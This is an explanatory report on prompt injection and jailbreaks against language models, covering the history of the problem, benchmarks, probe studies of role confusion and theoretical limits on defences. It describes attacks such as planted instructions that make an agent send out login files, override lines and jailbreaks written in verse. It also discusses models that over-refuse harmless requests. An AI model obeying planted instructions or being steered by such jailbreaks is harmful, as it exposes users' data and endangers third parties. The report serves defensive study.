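# Prompt attacks on large language models and defences written into the prompt

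## What is a prompt, and why does it carry both instructions and data?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, and so do the coding assistants, search tools and email helpers that companies build on the same models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, though in everyday speech the word means only what the user types. Some of the prompt comes from the company behind the product and some from the user. Much of the rest can come from people neither of them has met, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email.

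A prompt attack is any input that someone writes to make a model act against the rules or wishes of the people it serves. These attacks matter more than they did a few years ago because many models now work as agents, which use tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages and editing files. Developers can respond by retraining the model, filtering its inputs or outputs, or limiting what it can do. They can also change only the wording or layout of the prompt, which is called a prompt-based defence. This is by far the easiest option to try because it just means editing text. How much it can achieve depends on what happens to the text on its way into the model.

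### How an application builds a prompt

For example, a developer building a customer assistant for a company first writes a system prompt, which sets the model's task and rules: answer questions about our products, be polite, do not discuss competitors. The user's message comes next. If the question calls for facts, the application searches a collection of documents and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, a step called retrieval. If the model has tools, the prompt also lists and describes them.

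When a model uses tools, its prompt grows as it works. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, describes the cycle. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, and a program runs. The application appends the program's output to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. An agent that opens twenty web pages during a task therefore ends up with strangers' writing from all twenty in its prompt.

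Each message carries a role, a label for where the text came from. OpenAI uses five: system for its own messages, developer for those of the application's builder, user, assistant for what the model wrote, and tool for the output of programs. The application, not the model, sets these labels, and one label can cover text from different sources. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". When someone pastes a stranger's email into a chat box, the email gets the user label too. Developers can also send messages with the assistant label that the model never wrote.

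Up to this point the prompt is a list of separate, labelled messages. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, the software then converts the list into one sequence of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and often adds control tokens to mark who is speaking. In a format that OpenAI publishes, one special token opens a message, the role follows as a header, another token separates the header from the content, and a third closes the message. These markers are entries in the model's vocabulary like any other, and the one that opens a message is token number 200006.

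The model then predicts what comes next. If the tokens of the prompt are $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the model computes

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

that is, a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the model computes again on $n+1$ tokens. What a developer would like to have is closer to $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{instructions};\ \text{data})$, with two separate openings, where whatever goes in through the second can inform the answer but never direct it. The model has a single opening. The role markers sit in the same sequence as everything else, and any force they have comes from training on conversations in that format.

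Developers train models to give the roles different weight. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that when instructions from different sources conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. In the Model Spec itself, OpenAI gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match it.

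### Why anyone would want the mixture

Combining instructions and data in a single sequence creates a security problem, but it is also why language models are so easy to use. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) showed that one sentence of instruction, placed before whatever a user typed, was enough to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a translation service. He had also been pasting in the layout of a database's tables along with a question in plain English, and surprisingly often he got a usable database query back. The table layout is data and contains no instructions, yet it determines much of what the query has to look like.

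Examples work similarly. A developer who wants short, friendly replies to complaints can paste in a few old replies and let the model imitate them, without describing the style. Some documents also consist of instructions the user wants carried out, such as a software setup guide or a house style for reports. OpenAI allows a user or developer to delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none, for example by writing "Install this by following the guide." A model that never took direction from anything it read would be safer but useless for a lot of ordinary work.

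Instructions and data can be hard to tell apart even in harmless cases. Suppose a firm in Montreal sends a customer in Madrid a letter in English ending with "please reply in French". The customer pastes the letter into a translation app whose system prompt tells the model to translate everything the user sends into Spanish. The correct output is a Spanish letter that ends with the Spanish for "please reply in French".

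The model can make two opposite mistakes here. It may treat the sentence as an instruction rather than data and write the whole letter in French. Or it may drop the sentence as suspicious, perhaps because of a warning about instructions inside documents, so the customer never learns which language the firm wants. This report uses "fidelity" to mean keeping instruction-like text as content when the task needs it, which a defence can fail to do even when it looks secure.

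Now suppose the customer then asks for a draft reply. It should probably be in French, because the firm's wishes are now relevant. The same four words in the letter should be translated in the first task and more or less obeyed in the second. Nothing in the words marks this difference, so the model has to infer it from who asked for what, even when, as here, nobody is trying to trick anyone.

### Who attacks whom

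In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The user words a request to get an answer that the model's makers have tried to make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The user is trying to get around rules set by the developer or the company that trained the model, and the people who could be harmed are often outside the conversation.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, who is often the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in untrusted text, meaning text from someone with no authority to instruct the model, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The user makes an innocent request, the application adds the text to the prompt, and the model follows the planted instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications.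 A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

The two kinds of attack can look quite different. A request for help with a weapon is harmful whoever makes it. Asking an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address is an ordinary office request, and it becomes an attack only because of who wrote it and where the figures would go. Willison (2025) concludes in a March 2024 entry in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may block the first kind of attack but miss the second.

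He also argues there that prompt injection is much more serious than jailbreaking. He says a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the damage from an injection is limited only by what the application can reach. He seems right about injection, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on how capable the model is, because the more a model knows how to do, the more useful a refused answer is to the person trying to get it.

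### How the problem got its name

The earliest report was private. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes how the AI safety company emailed OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, received a confirmation within half an hour and sent further examples the next day. Preamble did not disclose the weakness publicly until September. Ten days after the first email, and apparently independently of it, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison has since credited that post with coining the term four months before he did.

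Few people noticed the problem before September 2022. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Preamble's researchers published a paper, the data researcher Riley Goodside then drew wide attention to the problem with a series of tweets, and Willison wrote about it on his blog the next day and called it prompt injection. In Goodside's first example, GPT-3 was set up to translate text. Instead of text to translate, he gave it a line telling it to ignore its directions and output a jeering phrase, which it did. Willison says in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he named the vulnerability but did not discover it.

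Within days there was a public demonstration on Twitter, where a recruitment startup had released a bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, and in one case to say that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Nobody was harmed, but the bot took in text from anyone and acted on it in public, which would cause trouble later.

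In these early cases the attacker typed or tweeted directly to the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who instead leave text where the application is likely to retrieve it, which they called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

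They also listed other routes, including emails that an assistant processes automatically, files that a model searches, and passages that users copy from a website and paste into a chat without reading closely. They foresaw stolen data, slanted summaries, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. Two of their observations still hold. Such attacks take little technical skill compared with earlier attacks on machine learning, and when a model with retrieval processes untrusted text, it comes close to running a stranger's program.

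Willison used "prompt injection" narrowly, for cases where a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted input and the input overrides the instructions. He holds that if the two haven't been joined, there is no prompt injection. Many people guessed at the meaning and took the term to cover any bad prompt entered into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues also used the broad sense, in which a user who gets round content restrictions is injecting prompts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the terms but notes that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. Other authors call the user's own attack "direct" injection.

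Jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap in some cases. Many chat products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who persuades the model to ignore those rules is both jailbreaking it and overriding the developer's text, which counts as prompt injection. But a figure for "prompt injection" in one paper may measure something quite different from a figure with the same name in another, so it helps to check who wrote each attack and whom it would harm.

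### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds a command by joining fixed text, which requests a certain user's record, to whatever the visitor typed into the name field. A malicious visitor types a name with punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command of their own, such as one to delete the table. The database receives a single string that doesn't show which part the visitor wrote, so it runs both commands.

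Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, never as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. The defence therefore doesn't depend on detecting suspicious names.

In September 2022 Willison hoped that language models could be called the same way, with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another, but he admitted that he had no idea how feasible this was. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, and was still open to attacks through the input. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but not this one. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original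 post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

In December 2025, the NCSC published the fullest case against the comparison with SQL injection, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argues that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in queries, so a fix can enforce a boundary that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a boundary that the technology itself doesn't have. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely, as they can with SQL injection.

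He prefers another comparison, the "confused deputy" of computer security, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

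His worry about the SQL analogy is mostly practical. Security staff who think they recognise the problem will expect a known fix, apply something that resembles it, and stop there. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had protected them, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

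The argument establishes that nothing in the design guarantees separation between instructions and data. Only measurement can settle how often a well-trained model will mistake data for an instruction, which could be rare or common. The argument is largely compatible with Willison's view, though he was still describing prompt injection as SQL injection with prompts in 2025. He has in mind the cause, which is that text from different people is joined in one string, and the two attacks do share that cause, but they don't share a cure.

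The letter from Montreal suggests a further difference, which neither of them stresses. A name in a database field should never act as a command, so separating data from commands completely does no harm. But the firm's request for a reply in French should sometimes affect what the model does, depending on the user's task, so completely separating instructions from data would sometimes give the wrong result.

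### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Suppose an attacker sends five malicious emails to each of 100 assistants, and 40 of the 500 emails work, hitting 30 different assistants. The rate is 8% per attempt but 30% per target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, that is about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a persistent attacker can be likely to succeed even when the rate per attempt is low.

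A defence that makes the model decline everything will reduce the attack success rate to zero, so researchers also measure utility and false refusals. Utility is how well the model still does its legitimate work with the defence in place, usually measured as the share of ordinary tasks it completes. A false refusal occurs when the model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. Willison's example is a question about how to kill all the Apache processes on a server. Apache is a web server program, and "kill" is the standard word for stopping a process.

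HarmBench, a test set that comes up often in this research, contains several hundred harmful requests for testing whether attacks can get a model to comply. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released it in 2024. A separate model, trained as a judge, classifies each answer by whether it actually carries out the harmful request.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released the same year, tests agents that read untrusted text. The agent works on a user's task in a simulated office, bank or travel service, while its tools return text that contains an attacker's instruction. Testers record whether the agent finished the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the attacker's instruction.

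## Why does a model not reliably tell instructions from data?

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's weakness. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures only how well a model separates instructions from data, without an attacker. It places each small, harmless request twice, once among the model's instructions and once in the data the model is working on. A model that separates the two would carry out the request only when it came as an instruction.

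### Counting how often a model obeys its data

In one example from Zverev and colleagues, the task is to judge whether the sentiment of a sentence about a disappointing product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The extra question is what a group of crows is called. A model that only judges sentiment is very unlikely to use the answer, "murder", so if the word appears, the model has answered the question. They call such a word a witness. When the question was inside the data, GPT-3.5 replied "neutral". GPT-4 replied that the sentiment was negative and then answered the question about crows.

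For test item $i$, let $w_i$ be the witness, $y_i^{I}$ the model's output when the request is among the instructions, and $y_i^{D}$ its output when the request is in the data. The separation score is

$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{number of items with } w_i \in y_i^{I} \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^{D}}{\text{number of items with } w_i \in y_i^{I}}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 200 items and produces the witness for 160 of them when the request is an instruction. For 40 of those 160, it also produces the witness when the request is in the data. It carried out the other 120 requests only as instructions, so its score is 120/160, or 75%. The score excludes the 40 items where the model didn't produce the witness when the request was an instruction, because if a model can't answer a question when asked directly, its failure to answer it in the data isn't evidence that it can tell instructions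 from data.

Zverev and colleagues' utility score is the share of all items that the model answers when asked directly, here 160/200 or 80%. It only measures success at very easy questions, but the separation score can mislead without it. A weak model that answers only 20 of the 200 questions when asked directly, and 2 of those 20 when they appear in the data, would get a separation score of 90%.

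A model also gets full credit under this score if it skips the request completely, though ignoring text is not the same as treating it as data. For example, a translation of the letter from Montreal would count as a success even if it left out the sentence about replying in French.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on SEP, a set of 9,160 items they built. They put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, an even smaller one from Google. Stronger models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can carry out both the task in the system prompt and the one in the data.

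These low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. Developers train models to do what users ask, so a model that answers a question in the user's message is often behaving correctly. When the researchers added a system prompt that identified the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, though it still carried out hundreds of requests it had been told to treat as data. GPT-4 had helped to write the test set, which may have given it an advantage. The seven openly available models improved much less, from an average of 37.5% to 52.6%. Retraining raised their average to 95.5%, but their utility score fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

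Current models are far more capable, but they still misidentify where text came from. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 of them on the opposite mistake, treating the user's own words as data. Each of the 300 test messages asks the model to edit a pasted text, then adds a casual remark from the user on the line below it. In one test, the pasted text was a technical question and the remark was "I barely slept last night". DeepSeek V4 Pro's edited version of the question mentioned a sleepless night.

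Every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 made it in 19.0% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29.3% and GPT-5.6-sol in 32.0%. Nothing in the prompt showed where the pasted text ended, so even a careful reader would get some of these wrong. Markers around the pasted text made the mistake less common but did not eliminate it.

The rates for the same three models rose to between 56% and 65% when the remark resembled the pasted text, as a code comment does when it follows code. These remarks also differed from the casual ones in meaning, so style may not account for the whole increase. Still, a model seems to rely partly on how text sounds when the text has no label. Prompt injection is a harder case because the tool output is labelled, but the planted instruction doesn't sound like tool output.

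### What a role label changes inside the model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal states to see whether the label or the style matters more. These states are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer, that a model computes as it processes a prompt. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers.

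Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would not have worked. User messages carry the user label, but they also sound like user messages, and the probe could have learned either. So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different labels: system, user, reasoning (for a model's private working before it answers), assistant and tool. The words were identical under all five labels, so only the effect of the label on the internal states could help the probe. For each token $t$ with internal state $h_t$, the trained probe gives

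$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

which is the probability that the token sits under a user label, judging by the internal state alone. The other roles have similar scores.

The researchers then collected real user messages from 200 conversations and labelled them as tool output, to imitate a prompt injection. Userness fell only slightly, whereas it should have fallen to almost nothing if the label determined how the model represented the text.

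| Model | Userness with the user label | Userness with the tool label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The probes assigned an average probability of at most 20% to the correct answer, tool output. Relabelling had even less effect on text written in the style of an assistant's reply. In another conversation, about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right labels, 83% with no labels and 85% when everything was labelled as user text. The researchers conclude that style and labels shift the model's internal state in the same direction, and style shifts it further. They call the result role confusion.

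To test whether this confusion has consequences, the researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to send a file of login details to an outside address. They kept the instruction's wording the same but varied the text around it, using 212 different framings, some of which claimed a source for the instruction. They ran 1,000 trials and grouped them by the average Userness of the planted instruction. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

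Ye and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed, because framings that claim the text comes from the user might make better attacks for reasons unrelated to Userness. A rise of ten percentage points in Userness still went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. Their new attack, based on the same weakness, succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all standard jailbreaks.

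This is good evidence that the Userness score measures something relevant to the attack, but weaker evidence that role confusion is *the* cause. The researchers changed the text rather than the model's internal state, and a change of framing could affect the model in several ways. The comparison between models also suggests that something else is involved. In a smaller test, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. Yet gpt-oss-120b had almost the same Userness score as gpt-oss-20b when user messages carried the tool label.

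The direct evidence comes from four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the 1,000 agent trials used only the smallest. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so they may have missed a record of the true label. Even if such a record exists, the success rates suggest that gpt-oss-20b, at least, makes poor use of it.

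Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, later tested an adapted version of the probes on two newer models. They used AUROC to measure how well various internal signals distinguish attacks from harmless text. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a Qwen 3.6 model, the role score had an AUROC of 0.82 for successful attacks against harmless text and 0.63 for failed attacks. On a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76.

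Role confusion predicts this pattern, although the difference on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey measured how much untrusted text resembled system text, whereas Ye and colleagues compared it with user text. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in length or wording could explain part of the result. Another signal, based on how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the untrusted text, identified successful attacks better on both models, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

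### Recognising an attack without knowing who is speaking

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an instruction planted in a web page. In what they call role perception, the model represents the page as tool output and so does not follow commands in it, however they are phrased. In attack memorisation, the model refuses because the instruction resembles the many attempts to steal password files it saw during training. Both produce the same refusal in a test that uses familiar attacks, but only role perception should also work on an attack unlike any in the training data.

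They conclude that current models rely mainly on memorisation. This would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests still fail when people keep revising their attacks. It also means that securing a model makes it less useful to ordinary users. A model that can't identify who asked for an upload has to treat every upload as a possible attack, including the ones its user wants, and this leads to false refusals.

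Perception and memorisation do not seem to be the only possibilities, though. An agent asked to summarise an encyclopedia article might refuse to send anyone a file simply because sending files has nothing to do with summarising, without knowing who wrote the instruction or having seen a similar attack. The right response to the letter from Montreal likewise depended on the task as well as the source.

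A model can also fall for an attack even when its internal state contains clear signs of it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes use the model's internal state just before it starts its response to predict whether the latest tool result contains a planted instruction. Their AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in their training data.

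The probes worked even on attacks that the researchers had revised until they succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. According to the summary by Gupta and Tembey, in 47% of 634 turns where the probe correctly flagged an injection, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that there was a risk but took no defensive action.

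In a further test, the researchers inserted a short passage about injection at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe fired. Attack success on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to zero in the hardest test settings. Some of these failures seem to happen because the model does not act on information it already has.

This is compatible with the role-confusion result, because the two sets of probes measure different things. A model's internal state can carry a sign that something is wrong with the tool output while still representing the planted instruction as a request from the user. Ye and colleagues might also argue that the ability to spot injections only reflects memorisation. But Dong and colleagues found the signal in two models before the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so training against attacks can't be its only source. Mistaking who is speaking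 is probably only part of why models obey planted instructions.

### Why later rules may carry less weight

System prompts tend to lose priority over user messages as they get longer, and Ye and colleagues used their probes on gpt-oss-20b to look for the reason. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a properly labelled system prompt at token 100. The probes scored unlabelled text at the very beginning as close to 100% system text, and the real system prompt as about 5%.

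So in this model, text seems to count as system text mainly because it comes first. The researchers also tested 160 prompts in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the system score to the user score, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone.

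A security rule at the end of a long system prompt may therefore have less force than the label suggests. But this finding comes from one model, and Ye and colleagues note that developers train their models on system prompts in very different ways.

### Does a theorem rule out protection?

All of this evidence concerns particular models, and better training might change the numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can give a broad class of models a perfect defence. These models first replace each token in a prompt with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they look up in a table. All text in the prompt shares the same table, so the word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's system prompt or a stranger's email.

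Their argument covers models that meet three conditions:

- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same embedding table and the same later layers.
- Nothing in the architecture keeps a permanent record of which text is trusted, in a form that untrusted text can't imitate or override.
- The decisions that matter for security, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, come out of this shared computation.

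Ordinary chat models meet all three. The authors then define a security property, which they call semantic-faithful control. Let $s$ be the trusted text, let $u$ and $u'$ be two versions of the untrusted text with the same meaning, and let $C$ be the probabilities the model gives to its security decisions. The property requires that

$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

for every choice of texts. For example, if a model refuses a harmful request in plain English, it must also refuse the same request in an unusual encoding or with meaningless characters added at the end.

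The proof begins with the fact that untrusted text has to influence the model's computation, because a model that took nothing from an email couldn't summarise it. A defence inside the model must therefore work out from the internal states which text to trust. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for that judgement is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

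where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of internal states are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable, so the defence has to depend on what the model learned in training. But there are endless ways to rewrite a text without changing its meaning, and training can include only a finite number of them. The theorem concludes that no mechanism working entirely inside the shared computation can guarantee the property for every input.

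The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero error, but it doesn't establish how far above zero the error must be. If TV is 0.98, the minimum error is 1%, and if TV is 0.9998, it is 0.01%. The theorem is consistent with both, though the first could mean a hundred times as many mistakes. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out only perfect prevention, and they recommend several layers of imperfect defences. David C makes a similar recommendation without using a theorem.

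Even the claim that perfection is impossible is less firmly established than the paper suggests. A model with a shared embedding table can satisfy the property perfectly by refusing every request, so the proof can't show that every such model must violate it. The proof shows that good behaviour on a finite set of examples does not guarantee good behaviour on all the others. This also applies to any other system that learns from examples, including a separate filter trained to catch attacks.

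The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. It lets a model's decisions depend on what the untrusted text means, but not on its encoding alone. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, in any wording or encoding, would satisfy it. A model that never obeyed planted instructions could still violate it by refusing some harmful user requests in one encoding but not in another. The paper does not provide the argument needed to connect this property to prompt injection.

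Another weak point is the assumption that trusted and untrusted text overlap. Single words obviously do, since system prompts and emails both contain "the" and "send". But a model also uses the surrounding text and the role labels, and the paper assumes without proof that the resulting internal states overlap too. In the one model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, the measured distance between the two kinds of text was smallest at the embedding stage and largest at layer 8. This measure can give a middling value even when two sets never overlap, so the result doesn't settle whether the internal states do.

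Pant and colleagues' own attack tests don't settle the question either. They tried five known types of attack on two small models, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and tone of some refusals, which the researchers take as a sign that untrusted text reaches the relevant part of the computation. They accept that these changes don't violate their property, because the models still refused.

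The most useful part of the paper may be its list of systems that the theorem doesn't cover. These include models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and products in which an outside program decides whether a tool may run. Models with separate embeddings for data, such as those in *ASIDE* (2025), are an early step towards processing the two separately. The theorem's argument doesn't apply to the systems on the list, but they could still be insecure.

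*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a similar result about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If a wrapper turns similar prompts into similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it can't make every output safe. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and those below 0.6 are safe, the wrapper leaves 0.59, 0.599 and 0.5999 unchanged, so it must leave 0.6 unchanged too. Under further conditions, it can't reduce the danger of prompts just above 0.6 enough to make them all safe. This result also has an obvious limitation, because it does not cover systems that can reject a prompt instead of rewriting it.

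### When the data really should change what the model does

Pant and colleagues think the way forward is for models to enforce a separation between instructions and data. Abdelnabi, who helped to devise the separation score, has since questioned whether that is the right goal. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, so a model that separates instructions from data perfectly could still be fooled by it. But if the claim is true, the agent needs it to do its job.

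They argue informally that this means any fixed rule will sometimes fail. If the agent accepts claims that the department approved a refund, it will sometimes pay an attacker who lies, and if it rejects them all, it will refuse refunds that the department did approve. An attacker can always describe a situation in which the requested action would be appropriate, and the agent often cannot check whether the description is true.

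This argument is about missing information, so it would also apply to a human clerk. The clerk could usually phone the head of department to confirm the approval. Similarly, an agent that can check the approval in a record outsiders can't edit is in a much better position than one that has only the email. Such a check doesn't change how the model represents the text.

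## How do crafted prompts lead to harmful outputs?

Paying a false refund claim is only one of the harms a prompt attack can cause. Prompt injection usually harms the model's user, while jailbreaks mostly endanger other people.

### What attackers can get

Jailbreaks get a model to produce forbidden content. Researchers test for them with requests on topics such as weapons, hacking, hate speech and invasions of privacy. Some requests ask for advice on self-harm, where the person who wrote the prompt may also be the victim.

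Prompt injection can corrupt a model's answers, for example by making it leave an important email out of a summary. If the model has tools, an injection can also leak private data, change files or spend money. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that tools also make jailbreaks more dangerous, because a prompt that makes a chatbot write a forbidden paragraph can make an agent read, write, send or run something. They also discuss attacks that reveal the system prompt. These do little damage if the prompt contains only general guidance on behaviour, but a lot if a developer has put passwords in it.

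### Competing aims and unfamiliar inputs

The best-known account of why refusal fails, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), proposes two explanations. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction and writing text that is very unlikely to follow the prompt, the model may comply despite its training to refuse.

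Their second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a wide range of text, including rare languages and encodings, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing new attacks around them. The attacks got answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests tried on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 taken from the developers' own safety testing. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, however inaccurate. In one control test, they reversed the meaning of the added instructions and GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

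They also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. Scaling does not resolve a conflict between training aims, and it could widen the gap in coverage because a more capable model understands more kinds of input.

The gap in coverage was still there two years later. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 harmful requests, both in prose and in verse versions written by a model. Unsafe answers rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse, which suggests that the models' refusals depend partly on a request's style and not only on its meaning.

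But "universal" is too strong. Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's, and Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse. These differences indicate that developers can greatly narrow the gap, though the experiment doesn't show how. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the effect grew with model size, from less than 1 percentage point to about 5. That fits the prediction about scale, but smaller models may just be worse at understanding the request in a poem.

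One model wrote all 1,200 poems, and Bisconti and colleagues did not separate the effects of metre, metaphor and storytelling. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar style weakens refusal, but weaker evidence about poetry in particular.

### Refusal that depends on the opening words

Another explanation concerns where in an answer the model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals tend to begin the same way. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

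The base model, the version before safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing every answer to begin with a short refusal phrase reduced this to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each point in a harmful answer. Let $x$ be the request and $y_{<k}$ the harmful answer up to, but not including, token $k$. The difference at position $k$ is

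$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to the next token. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

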